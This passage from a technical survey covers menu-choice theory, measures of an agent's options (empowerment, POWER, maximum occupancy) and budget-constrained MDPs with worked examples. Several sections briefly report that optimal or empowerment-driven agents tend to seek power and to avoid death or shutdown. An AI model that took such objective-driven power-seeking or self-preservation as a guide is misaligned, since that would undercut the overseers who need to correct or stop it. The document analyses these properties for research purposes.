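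Econometric models often attach a separate random term to each action, including choosing a menu, because this makes them easier to estimate. Frick and colleagues show that an agent in such a model usually decides as early as possible, even when waiting is free and would bring useful information, because the agent then receives the random terms sooner. They also show that if these terms are independent, the agent sometimes picks a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it, though less than half the time. Estimating this model on data from people who value flexibility can give the wrong discount factor.

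A larger menu does not help a person who learns nothing before she chooses from it. *Subjective Dynamic Information Constraints* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2016) models a person with limited attention who decides what to learn about the state of the world, where her decision affects what she can learn later. Piermont and colleagues consider someone who learns her tastes only by trying things. For example, a young researcher finds out which field suits her by working in several, and she would not find out by waiting.

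### Counting alternatives as a measure of freedom

Some economists and philosophers value a larger menu for the freedom it gives, whatever the person ends up choosing. Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom* that, in this literature, A ⪰ B means menu A provides at least as much freedom of opportunity as menu B. This ranking concerns freedom and need not match anyone's preferences.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

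- Indifference: {a} ~ {b} for any two alternatives. A menu of one item gives no choice, so all such menus give equal freedom.
- Monotonicity: {a, b} ≻ {a} whenever a and b differ.
- Independence: if c is in neither A nor B, then A ⪰ B exactly when A ∪ {c} ⪰ B ∪ {c}.

Each axiom seems mild, but together they require ranking menus by the number of items. For example, {a, b} and {c, d} must tie. Adding b to both sides of {a} ~ {c} gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}, and adding c to both sides of {b} ~ {d} gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size tie, and monotonicity with independence ranks larger menus above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting rule naive.

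An obvious objection is that this rule gives a traveller who can choose between a red car and a blue car as much freedom as one who can choose between a red car and a train. The rule ranks the blue car alone and the train alone equally, and independence requires that they stay equal when the red car is added to each. Kreps's last axiom is weaker. It requires only that an option that adds no value to a menu still add none after the menu is enlarged, so a valuable option can lose its value when something similar is already available.

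The rule also counts alternatives that nobody would want. Under it, a menu of steak and sawdust offers more freedom than steak alone, and as much as steak and salad. One remedy is to count only essential alternatives, those whose removal would reduce freedom, but someone then has to judge which are essential. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, instead use Kreps's theorem to rank menus by several preferences at once. Sawdust adds nothing if it isn't the best item under any of these preferences, and a blue car adds little unless some of them depend on colour.

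These repairs reintroduce judgements about what people might want. Counting avoids such judgements, which is an advantage if freedom matters regardless of preference, or if nobody can say which preferences to include. The same choice arises between empowerment, which in deterministic settings depends only on the number of reachable states, and POWER, which averages the best attainable value over many reward functions.

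Choices between ordinary menus can't show which view a person holds. The woman who ranks menus of up to three dishes by length satisfies both Pattanaik and Xu's axioms and Kreps's, so she may value choice for its own sake, or she may have the A tastes or the B tastes.

### The case for smaller menus

People also pay to have fewer alternatives. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, which violates monotonicity. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of temptation, published in 2001, replaces monotonicity with a condition that ranks a union between its parts: if x ⪰ y, then x ⪰ x ∪ y ⪰ y. Their formula for the value of a menu is

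V(x) = max over b in x of [ u(b) + v(b) ] − max over b in x of v(b)

where u measures how good she thinks an item is when she plans ahead and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose u is 5 for fruit and 2 for cake, and v is 0 for fruit and 2 for cake. A menu of fruit is worth 5 and a menu of cake is worth 2. If both are available, she chooses fruit, since 5 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the cake costs her 2. The menu is therefore worth only 3. If v for cake rises to 4, she gives in, and the menu with both is worth 2, the same as cake alone.

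Their condition effectively allows only one source of temptation. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who might crave something sweet or something salty. Adding a sweet snack to a healthy one exposes her to the craving for sweets, and adding a salty snack instead exposes her to the craving for salt. A menu with all three snacks exposes her to both cravings, so she can rank it below either two-snack menu. The condition rules out this ranking.

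Dekel and colleagues therefore drop monotonicity and allow any number of tastes, some of which count against a menu. When a menu's value is a weighted sum over tastes, a positive weight represents a wish for flexibility under that taste and a negative weight a wish for commitment. When the menus contain lotteries, her choices determine the sign of each weight. She can want a choice of main courses because her appetite varies, and still prefer that the restaurant not offer dessert.

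Temptation is only one reason to prefer a shorter menu. A negotiator may gain by giving up the ability to make concessions, and long menus take effort to read. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) uses a single parameter to cover both agents who like larger menus and agents who dislike them, with a penalty that depends on menu size. This is convenient for estimation, but the penalty for adding an option is the same whether it is a salad or a tempting cake.

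### What evidence could tell the motives apart

A person's choices between menus show whether she wants an extra item, and her later choices from the menu help to show why. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine the two kinds of data. In their model, if she strictly prefers a menu with an extra item, she must sometimes choose that item from it. Conversely, if she sometimes chooses the item for a reason other than indifference, adding it must make the menu strictly better. One can rule out indifference by altering the items slightly and checking that she still sometimes chooses the added one.

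If both conditions hold, she correctly anticipates her later tastes, and the combined data also separate her beliefs from her utilities. How often she orders steak shows how likely the steak-loving taste is, so the data would distinguish the two women who made identical choices between menus.

| Why the extra item matters to her | When choosing a menu | When choosing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes may change | Pays to add it | Sometimes chooses it |
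| She values choice itself | Pays to add it | May never choose it |
| She overestimates a future taste | Pays to add it | Never chooses it |
| It tempts her | Pays to remove it | Gives in or resists |

Someone who pays to have an item on the menu and then never chooses it may have mispredicted her tastes, or she may value having the choice. Experience might distinguish the two, because someone who was mistaken should stop paying once she notices that she never orders the salad, while someone who values the choice should continue. Rare tastes also make the behaviour hard to interpret, since someone who wants the salad on 5% of evenings has a 60% chance of not ordering it in ten dinners.

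Resisted temptation is easier to recognise, since the decision-maker pays to remove an item she wouldn't have chosen. Ahn and Sarver assume monotonicity, so their theorem doesn't cover temptation, but they cite it as a case where unchosen items can affect a menu's value.

Economists rarely see one person choose from the same menu many times. Instead, they see many people, who have usually selected their own menus. Frick and colleagues give an example with two schools. At one school, 30% of parents choose a private after-school centre over staying at home or using the school's own programme. The other school has no programme, and only 20% choose the private centre. Adding a programme can't make the same group of parents more likely to choose the private centre, so the parents at the two schools must differ. If the first school fills its places by lottery, the choices of applicants who lose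 the draw show how that school's parents would choose from the shorter menu.

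## Measures that count or weigh the futures an agent can reach

Kreps derives a list of tastes from a person's choices between menus. A newly bought delivery robot has made no choices, and its owner may not know what it will have to deliver. Some researchers therefore measure flexibility from the dynamics alone, meaning the actions available in each state and where they lead. Some also make this measure the agent's goal, so that the agent keeps its options open without needing a reward.

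Three such measures are empowerment, POWER and the maximum occupancy principle. Given two states, they often rank the same one as more open, but they count different things.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". The options must be visible, so a robot that can switch on a distant light but cannot detect the light gains no empowerment from the switch.

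Empowerment over n steps is

E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′)

where s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state or sensor reading at the end, and p gives the probability of each sequence. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two, which is how many bits the end state reveals about the actions that led to it:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [ P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s) ]

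The sum runs over all sequences a and end states s′, and P(s′ | s) is the overall chance of ending in s′ when the sequences follow p. Information theorists call the maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes.

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reach, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. A robot that can reach either of two rooms has 1 bit, and one that can reach any of eight has 3 bits. Noise lowers empowerment even if every room stays reachable. With two rooms, a robot that ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time has 0.53 bits, and one that does so half the time has zero.

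Taking the maximum over the action distribution p keeps redundant actions from hiding a real choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks actions uniformly, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, because it rarely picks the one action that differs. The maximising p gives that action probability one half, which raises the mutual information to 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct choices.

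The distribution p is used only to score the state, and the agent doesn't have to act according to it. An agent driven by empowerment usually scores each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest score. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, since nine actions over five steps already make 59,049 sequences.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew to explain the appeal of empowerment. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't work this out by imagining their whole lives with and without it. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness using only local knowledge of what actions do. An agent with zero empowerment can't perceptibly affect anything, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay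 alive. They also suggest that evolved organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal, but say the evidence is not conclusive.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start with an MDP that has no reward function and choose a probability distribution over the reward functions it might have. Then

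POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V_R(s) is the optimal value of s under reward function R, and the expectation is over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single reward: an agent that moves to a state with reward r and stays there for ever earns γr/(1 − γ), which the factor turns back into r.

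Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to any of n absorbing states has POWER n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n draws. This is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and about 0.95 for twenty. Extra states soon add very little to POWER, while empowerment, log₂ n, grows without limit.

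POWER has the same form as Kreps's value of a menu, with reward functions in place of tastes, but the researcher chooses which reward functions to include. Turner and colleagues point out that the result depends on this choice. If the only possible reward function pays 1 in a particular absorbing state and nothing elsewhere, that state has the highest possible POWER, even though the agent can never leave it.

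The definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. Suppose one state leads to two rooms through doors that are easy to find. Another leads to three rooms, but the doors to two of them are hidden among more doors than anyone could try. POWER is higher for the second state (3/4 against 2/3), although in practice an agent there will reach only one room. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward function instead of the optimal one. Under that version the second state scores only 1/2, below the first state's 2/3.

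### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse the usual relation between reward and movement. They propose that agents eat in order to keep moving and acting in varied ways, and that variety is the goal. Their maximum occupancy agent chooses its policy π to maximise

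V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α · H(A | sₜ) + β · H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s is H(A | s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, if all actions are equally likely. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, so it measures the environment's randomness. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Setting β to zero leaves only action-path entropy, and adding a reward to that gives the kind of objective Massiani and colleagues used in their cliff grid.

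Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive entropy from three requirements on C(p), the gain from following a path of probability p. The gain must be smooth, be larger for rarer paths, and add up over steps. A path made of two steps with probabilities p and q has probability pq, so the third requirement means that C(pq) = C(p) + C(q). They prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, meets all three requirements, and the average of this gain is entropy.

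The optimal values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which a soft maximum replaces the usual one:

V(s) = α ln Σ over a of exp( [ β · H(S′ | s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ] / α )

The agent takes each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. It prefers actions that lead to more varied futures, but every available action has a nonzero probability. If β is zero and there is no reward, changing α rescales all the values without changing the policy.

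### Three versions of one hub

In a simple example, an agent can go left or right. Left leads to an absorbing state, where the only action is to stay. Right leads to a hub with three actions, each leading to a different absorbing state.

Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the hub and zero on the left. POWER under independent uniform rewards is 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 on the left. An agent that moves to the state with the higher value of either measure always goes right.

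The action-entropy maximiser (α = 1, β = 0) values the absorbing states at 0 and the hub at ln 3. At the start, going left has weight exp(0) = 1 and going right has weight exp(γ ln 3) = 3^γ, so the agent goes right with probability 3^γ/(1 + 3^γ). This probability is 0.73 when γ is 0.9 and approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. In that limit, all four paths are equally likely.

If two of the hub's actions instead lead to the same state, the agent has only two distinct destinations, so empowerment falls to 1 bit and POWER to 2/3. The agent still has three actions to randomise over, so its action entropy is unchanged and it still goes right with probability 3/4.

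In another version, the hub has one action, and chance decides which of the three absorbing states follows. The agent has no control there, so empowerment is zero and POWER is 1/2, the same as on the left. Action entropy at the hub is also zero, so an agent with β = 0 goes left or right with equal probability. But an agent with β = 1 counts the environment's randomness as value, so it values the hub at ln 3 and goes right with probability 3/4, as before.

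| Hub | Empowerment | POWER | Chance of going right, β = 0 | Chance of going right, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, three states | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Three actions, two states | 1 bit | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One action, three random states | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. POWER measures how good the best of those outcomes is likely to be. Action entropy counts the ways an agent can act, regardless of where they lead. A positive β extends the count to outcomes that only chance decides.

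Action entropy therefore depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If opening a door with the left arm and opening it with the right arm are separate actions, a room with that door has higher action entropy than if they are one action. Merging the duplicate actions in the second hub would lower the chance of going right from 3/4 to 2/3. Empowerment and POWER don't depend on this, but they do depend on which states the modeller treats as different. A red car and a blue car count as two outcomes for empowerment unless the sensor ignores colour, and for POWER unless the reward functions nearly always assign them the same reward.

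### End points and paths

Standard empowerment depends only on where the agent is after n steps, and Turner and colleagues use small examples to show the problems this causes. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, goes to either of two rooms, must then return to the hall, and repeats this forever. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit if n is odd and zero if n is even. POWER has no n-step horizon, and under uniform rewards it approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

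Another example shows how the measures treat control along the way. In each of two buildings, a robot passes through one of two rooms and then ends in one of two others. In the first building, its choice of intermediate room determines the final one. In the second, it can choose each room independently. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings whether n is 1 or 2. With γ = 1/2, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second, because only the second lets the robot combine the best intermediate room with the best final one. Action entropy is also higher in the second building, which has four paths instead of two.

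Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the channel capacity from actions to whole trajectories might fix the problem with empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses such a definition. In deterministic environments, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so the two buildings score 1 bit and 2 bits.

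Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment can't serve as a reward that accumulates step by step, because the mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states is not the sum of the information at each step. This is because states also influence later actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment using directed information, which leaves out that influence and is a sum over steps. The objection therefore applies to some versions of empowerment, including the usual one, but not all.

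### What occupancy-maximising agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested their principle in five simulated environments. In most of them, they compared an occupancy agent, which follows the principle, with a survival agent, which receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive and nothing once it is dead. To vary the survival agent's behavior, they usually made it choose actions at random with a fixed probability, set so that both agents lived equally long. The occupancy agent had β = 0 unless stated otherwise.

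The occupancy agent avoids death by the same mechanism as in the hub example, but the difference in value is much larger. Death is an absorbing state with one action, so its value is zero. For an agent with nine actions in every state and γ = 0.99, staying alive has an expected value of ln 9/(1 − 0.99), or about 220. The agent would therefore be more than 10⁹⁴ times as likely to take a given safe step as a fatal one. At the start of the hub example, going left gives up only one later choice, and the agent still goes left a quarter of the time.

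The first environment was a grid of four rooms with 104 locations and food in one corner of each room. Moving or waiting used 1 unit of energy per step, the agent could store 100 units, and it died at zero. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent visited all four rooms, and it reached every location unless each visit to the food gave little energy. The survival agent spent most of its time near one food source, even though it acted at random 45% of the time. An agent that always moved at random died before seeing much of the grid. When the occupancy agent was low on energy and close to food, its policy allowed only the action leading to the food.

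Another grid had a mouse, a cat that chased it, a shelter that the cat couldn't enter, and food in a corner. The occupancy-driven mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run to the food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The survival-driven mouse's strategy also kept it alive, but it went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

The third task was to keep a pole on a moving cart within 36 degrees of vertical. The survival agent held the pole almost upright, as far as possible from failure. The occupancy agent swung it through a wide range of angles and sometimes took the cart close to the end of its track. An occupancy agent stays out of absorbing states, but it doesn't necessarily stay far from them.

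With positive β, an agent also seeks randomness in its environment. When one of the four rooms moved the agent about at random, a higher β drew it into that room, and a γ closer to 1 kept it out because it couldn't reliably reach food from there. In the cart task, noise in half of the track attracted agents with positive β, which sometimes shortened their lifespans significantly. In a fourth environment, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, though the agent would value a random-number generator in the same way.

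The last test used a simulated four-legged robot whose dynamics were too complex for an exact solution. After 3 million training steps with no reward, the occupancy robot walked, jumped and spun without falling, while the survival robots mostly stood still. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added an energy store and a food source, the occupancy robot went straight to the food and then wandered away from it. It reached the food faster than the survival robots did, even when the comparison excluded one of the five survival robots, which often failed to arrive.

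An agent that maximised empowerment was also tested in the four rooms and on the cart. It preferred states with many options but made little use of them. In the rooms, it alternated between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it kept the pole upright, where small pushes have the largest effects.

These results show that an agent can find food and avoid predators without any reward for doing so. They are weaker evidence that maximising occupancy is better than maximising reward, because the main comparison is of how varied the agents' behaviour was, which only the occupancy agent was trying to maximise. The survival agent also had to act equally randomly in every state, so it had to stay far from danger to survive its own random moves. The occupancy agent could vary its actions only where this was safe.

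### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that these drives are variations on one idea. In each of them, an agent seeks as much variety as possible subject to some constraint. For empowerment, two ways of writing mutual information show this:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first expression is large when the agent's actions vary and an observer could work out from the outcome which action it took. The second is large when the outcomes vary and the actions determine them. The hub with one action has three possible outcomes, but the action does not determine which one occurs, so the two terms cancel and empowerment is zero.

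Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, adds another constraint. Its agents choose plans that keep their observations close to those they prefer or expect, such as a normal body temperature, while reducing their uncertainty. Kiefer builds on an earlier result that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all plans are equally good at producing the preferred observations. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that an agent minimising expected free energy, the standard quantity in active inference, follows a deterministic policy unless actions tie. Kiefer replies that fuller versions of the theory also maximise the entropy of the choice between plans.

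Kiefer argues that the maximum occupancy principle has a hidden constraint, because its simulations represent death as a state with one action and zero entropy forever. When a real organism dies, it decomposes, and its matter spreads into far more arrangements. By that measure death has high entropy, and an agent that maximizes entropy should favor it.

This objection is strongest when β is positive. Suppose we replace the absorbing state on the left of the hub example with eight states, and the environment moves the agent among them at random for ever. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the left has a value of ln 8/(1 − 0.99), or about 208, and the agent almost always goes there. With β = 0, the agent gains nothing from this randomness and still goes right with probability close to 3/4. Kiefer notes that most of the experiments used β = 0.

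Even then, the result depends on the modeller's decision to give a dead agent only one action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show this with an agent that measures its randomness relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. Every state, including death, then has the same best score of zero, so the agent moves at random and soon dies. The original agent avoids death because it counts actions in absolute terms and the model gives it fewer of them once it is dead.

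Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment, since the agent would then prefer actions with predictable results. The approximation accounts for randomness in an action's result, but not for different actions that lead to the same state. In the hub with two such actions, nothing is random, so β has no effect and the agent still counts three options.

### Whether the options are worth having

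Counting futures, like counting the items on a menu, is open to the objection that a count ignores how good they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues raise this objection for a machine that assists a person. Suppose the machine can offer her one of two control panels. The first opens any one of three doors. The second always opens the same door but lets her turn each of ten lights on or off, which gives 1,024 end states. Empowerment is 1.58 bits for the first panel and 10 bits for the second, even if she cares only about which room she can enter.

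Salge and colleagues defend empowerment as a guide to which option is preferable when everything else is equal, and as a stand-in for long-term success when an agent has no specific task. That defence covers the corkscrew, but it rarely applies to a choice between two panels, because they usually differ in other ways too.

Another reply is to restrict what counts as an outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. A sensor that registers only the woman's room would give the first panel 1.58 bits and the second zero. But someone has to choose what the sensor registers, which means deciding in advance what matters to her.

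One could also count only the decisions that make a difference. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) do this in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* to explain a robot's route to its users. They call a state critical if its best and worst actions differ enough in expected outcome, and they measure flexibility by the number of actions available in the critical states still ahead. In their example, going east leaves four such actions and going south leaves two. But one of the two actions left after going south leads to a dead end, so the count still includes options that no one would want. In a survey of 100 people, explanations that mentioned flexibility improved understanding but added little to trust, while saying that a route was the shortest added more.

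POWER takes the quality of outcomes into account directly, but only as well as its distribution of reward functions reflects that quality. If every end state has an independent uniform reward, POWER is about 0.999 for the panel with the lights and 0.75 for the panel with the doors, so it wrongly ranks the lights higher, as empowerment does. If the reward depends only on the room, POWER is 0.5 for the lights and 0.75 for the doors, so it ranks the doors higher.

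Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to start from a list of goals the person might have. Their measure, which they adapt from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham, is

log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

where C(s, g) is the discounted probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and higher values favour certainty over breadth. With ζ = 1, two goals that she would achieve half the time count as much as one she is sure to achieve, and with ζ = 2 they count half as much before the logarithm. If her possible goals are the three rooms, the doors score log₂ 3 and the lights score log₂ 1 = 0.

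They then prove a chain of inequalities linking this measure to empowerment through what they call goal revelation, the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. A high score for achieving goals guarantees a certain amount of revelation, because an observer can infer a person's goal if she reliably achieves it. Revelation can't exceed empowerment, because her goal can affect the world only through her actions.

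The guarantees don't hold in the other direction. The panel with the lights has high empowerment but reveals nothing about which room she wants. If someone rewires the panel with the doors so that each button opens the wrong one, and she keeps pressing the labelled buttons, an observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer her goal perfectly, though she never achieves it. The measure uses an assumed model of her behaviour, and the rewired panel scores badly only if that model has her keep pressing those buttons. If she learns the new wiring, she can reach every room again. Empowerment, which assumes nothing about her behaviour, is the same in all these cases.

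Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the three quantities in randomly generated one-step environments that excluded both failures. The scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

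## Constraints as budgets: expected-cost limits and their optimal policies

An agent can maximise a measure of flexibility, while a constraint limits what it may use up, such as electricity, money or an allowance of failures. Most of the CMDP literature treats a limit on expected total cost as a budget to be used up.

As before, the expected discounted cost J_C(π) must not exceed the budget δ, and the agent maximises its expected discounted reward, now written J_r(π). The slack, δ − J_C(π), is the part of the budget that the policy, on average, never uses. Budget saved for later use is not slack, because J_C includes the later use. For example, a robot that saves charge in the morning and uses it in the afternoon has no slack.

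### A machine with three speeds

Suppose a machine in a workshop can idle, run slowly or run fast at each step. The reward is the value of what it makes, and the cost is the electricity it uses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, repeating an action forever gives a total discounted reward and cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times their one-step values.

| Action | Reward per step | Cost per step | Total reward | Total cost |
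|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the budget is 3 units of electricity, the machine can't run slowly all the time, because that uses 4. It can run slowly with probability 0.75 at each step and idle otherwise, which on average uses 3 units and earns 3.75. Running fast with probability 0.3 would also use 3 units on average but would earn only 3, because fast running earns 1 per unit of electricity, compared with 1.25 for slow running.

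If the budget is 7, running the machine slowly all the time leaves 3 units of electricity. Switching from slow to fast would use 6 more units and earn 5 more. The 3 spare units are half of what the switch needs, so the best policy chooses slow and fast with equal probability and earns 7.5 in total. Each of the last 3 units now adds only 5/6, or about 0.83, to the earnings.

### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

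Comparing rewards per unit of cost is enough here because the machine has only one state. In most problems, an action affects which states the agent reaches later. Changing the policy in one state then changes how often the agent visits all the others, so the total reward is a complicated function of the action probabilities. The standard solution, set out in Altman's 1999 book, is to choose the visit frequencies directly.

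The occupancy measure of a policy gives the discounted frequency of each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If the process continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise restarts from a newly drawn initial state, then ρ(s, a) is the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a.

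Total reward and total cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ r(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

subject to Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ c(s, a) · ρ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second line contains the flow equations. The left side of each is the share of steps the agent spends in s′, and the right side adds the share that comes from fresh starts to the share that comes from moves out of any state, including s′ itself.

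Suppose a robot starts in a hall, goes straight to a room and stays there. With γ = 0.9, it spends 0.1 of its steps in the hall and 0.9 in the room. The room's flow equation holds because no run starts in the room and every step from either place leads to it: 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9). No policy could raise the room's share to 0.95, because one step in ten starts a new run in the hall.

The budget must be multiplied by 1 − γ because the frequencies are too. With γ = 0.9, a total budget of 3 becomes 0.3 per step, the amount the machine uses when it runs slowly 75% of the time. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (Le Ny, 2009) omit the factor here, which would make the machine's limit ten times too high.

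Any solution ρ of the flow equations gives a policy that takes each action in a state in proportion to its frequency there, so that π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum is over all actions a′ in that state. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why the agent needs no memory. For any policy, even one that uses the whole history, there is a memoryless policy that takes the actions in each state in the same proportions. Both policies' frequencies satisfy the flow equations, which have only one solution once the proportions are fixed. The two policies therefore have the same frequencies, and so the same expected reward and cost.

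### The price of a unit of budget

A designer can also enforce a budget by charging for what the agent uses. If each unit of cost has a price λ ≥ 0, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The Lagrangian combines the reward, the cost and the budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − δ )

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach for a given λ, and let R*(δ) be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the budget δ. Any policy that stays within the budget has an L at least as large as its reward, so D(λ) is never below R*(δ). In a finite model, the lowest value of D equals R*(δ), by the duality theorem of linear programming. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extends this result to models with countably many states, under certain conditions.

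For the machine with a budget of 3, slow running is the best choice at a price of 1. Its net total is 5 − 4 = 1, so D is 1 + 3 = 4. At a price of 1.5, running at either speed has a negative net total, so the machine idles and D is 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. D is lowest at a price of 1.25, where it is 3.75, the same as the reward of the best policy within the budget.

The price that minimises D is the shadow price, λ*. It is the extra reward obtainable from one more unit of budget:

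| Budget | Best policy | Total reward | Gain from one more unit | Loss from one unit less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow 75%, idle 25% | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Slow | 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 7 | Slow 50%, fast 50% | 7.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | Fast | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 12 | Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best reward, plotted against the budget, is a series of straight segments that become less steep as the budget grows. At a corner, such as a budget of 4, the gain from one more unit differs from the loss from one less, and any price between the two minimises D. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) uses this shape to study which medical tests to order on a limited budget, with the shadow price as the slope of the segment. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies shadow prices to an AI system that answers questions by searching a database of linked facts. The system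 has separate budgets for tokens, delay and the number of links it collects, and each price is the accuracy that another unit would add.

A single inequality, which follows from R*(δ) = D(λ*), has several uses. For every policy π,

J_r(π) ≤ R*(δ) − λ* · ( δ − J_C(π) )

A policy with x units of slack therefore earns at least λ*x less than the best policy. If the machine has a budget of 7 and leaves one unit unused, it earns at least 0.83 less than the best policy, however it uses the other six.

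Applying the inequality to the policy with the lowest expected cost gives an upper bound on λ*, which *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses to limit the search for λ*. The bound is the difference in reward between the best policy and the lowest-cost one, divided by the lowest-cost policy's slack. When the budget is 7, idling has 7 units of slack, so λ* is at most 7.5/7, or about 1.07. If even the lowest-cost policy used nearly the whole budget, the bound would be very loose, and a small increase in the budget might add a lot of reward.

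The shadow price also gives an upper bound on the value of a different budget. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) derives bounds of this kind to avoid solving the problem again. With a budget of 3, the value is 3.75 and the shadow price is 1.25, so a budget of 7 is worth at most 3.75 + 4 × 1.25 = 8.75. The true value is 7.5, because the shadow price drops once the machine is running slowly all the time.

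The shadow price can also make idling worthwhile. Suppose that at each step demand is high or normal with equal chance, and that high demand doubles the reward for running. With a budget of 3, the optimal policy is to idle when demand is normal and, when demand is high, to run slowly two-thirds of the time and fast one-third of the time. This policy earns 6.67, while running slowly 75% of the time regardless of demand earns 5.63. Idling is better under normal demand because running slowly then earns only 1.25 per unit of electricity, less than the shadow price, which is now 1.67.

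The machine skips a profitable step because using the electricity later has a higher expected return, much as the learning planner in the valley passed up an immediate gain. It still uses its whole budget, and the linear program finds this policy without any bonus for holding back.

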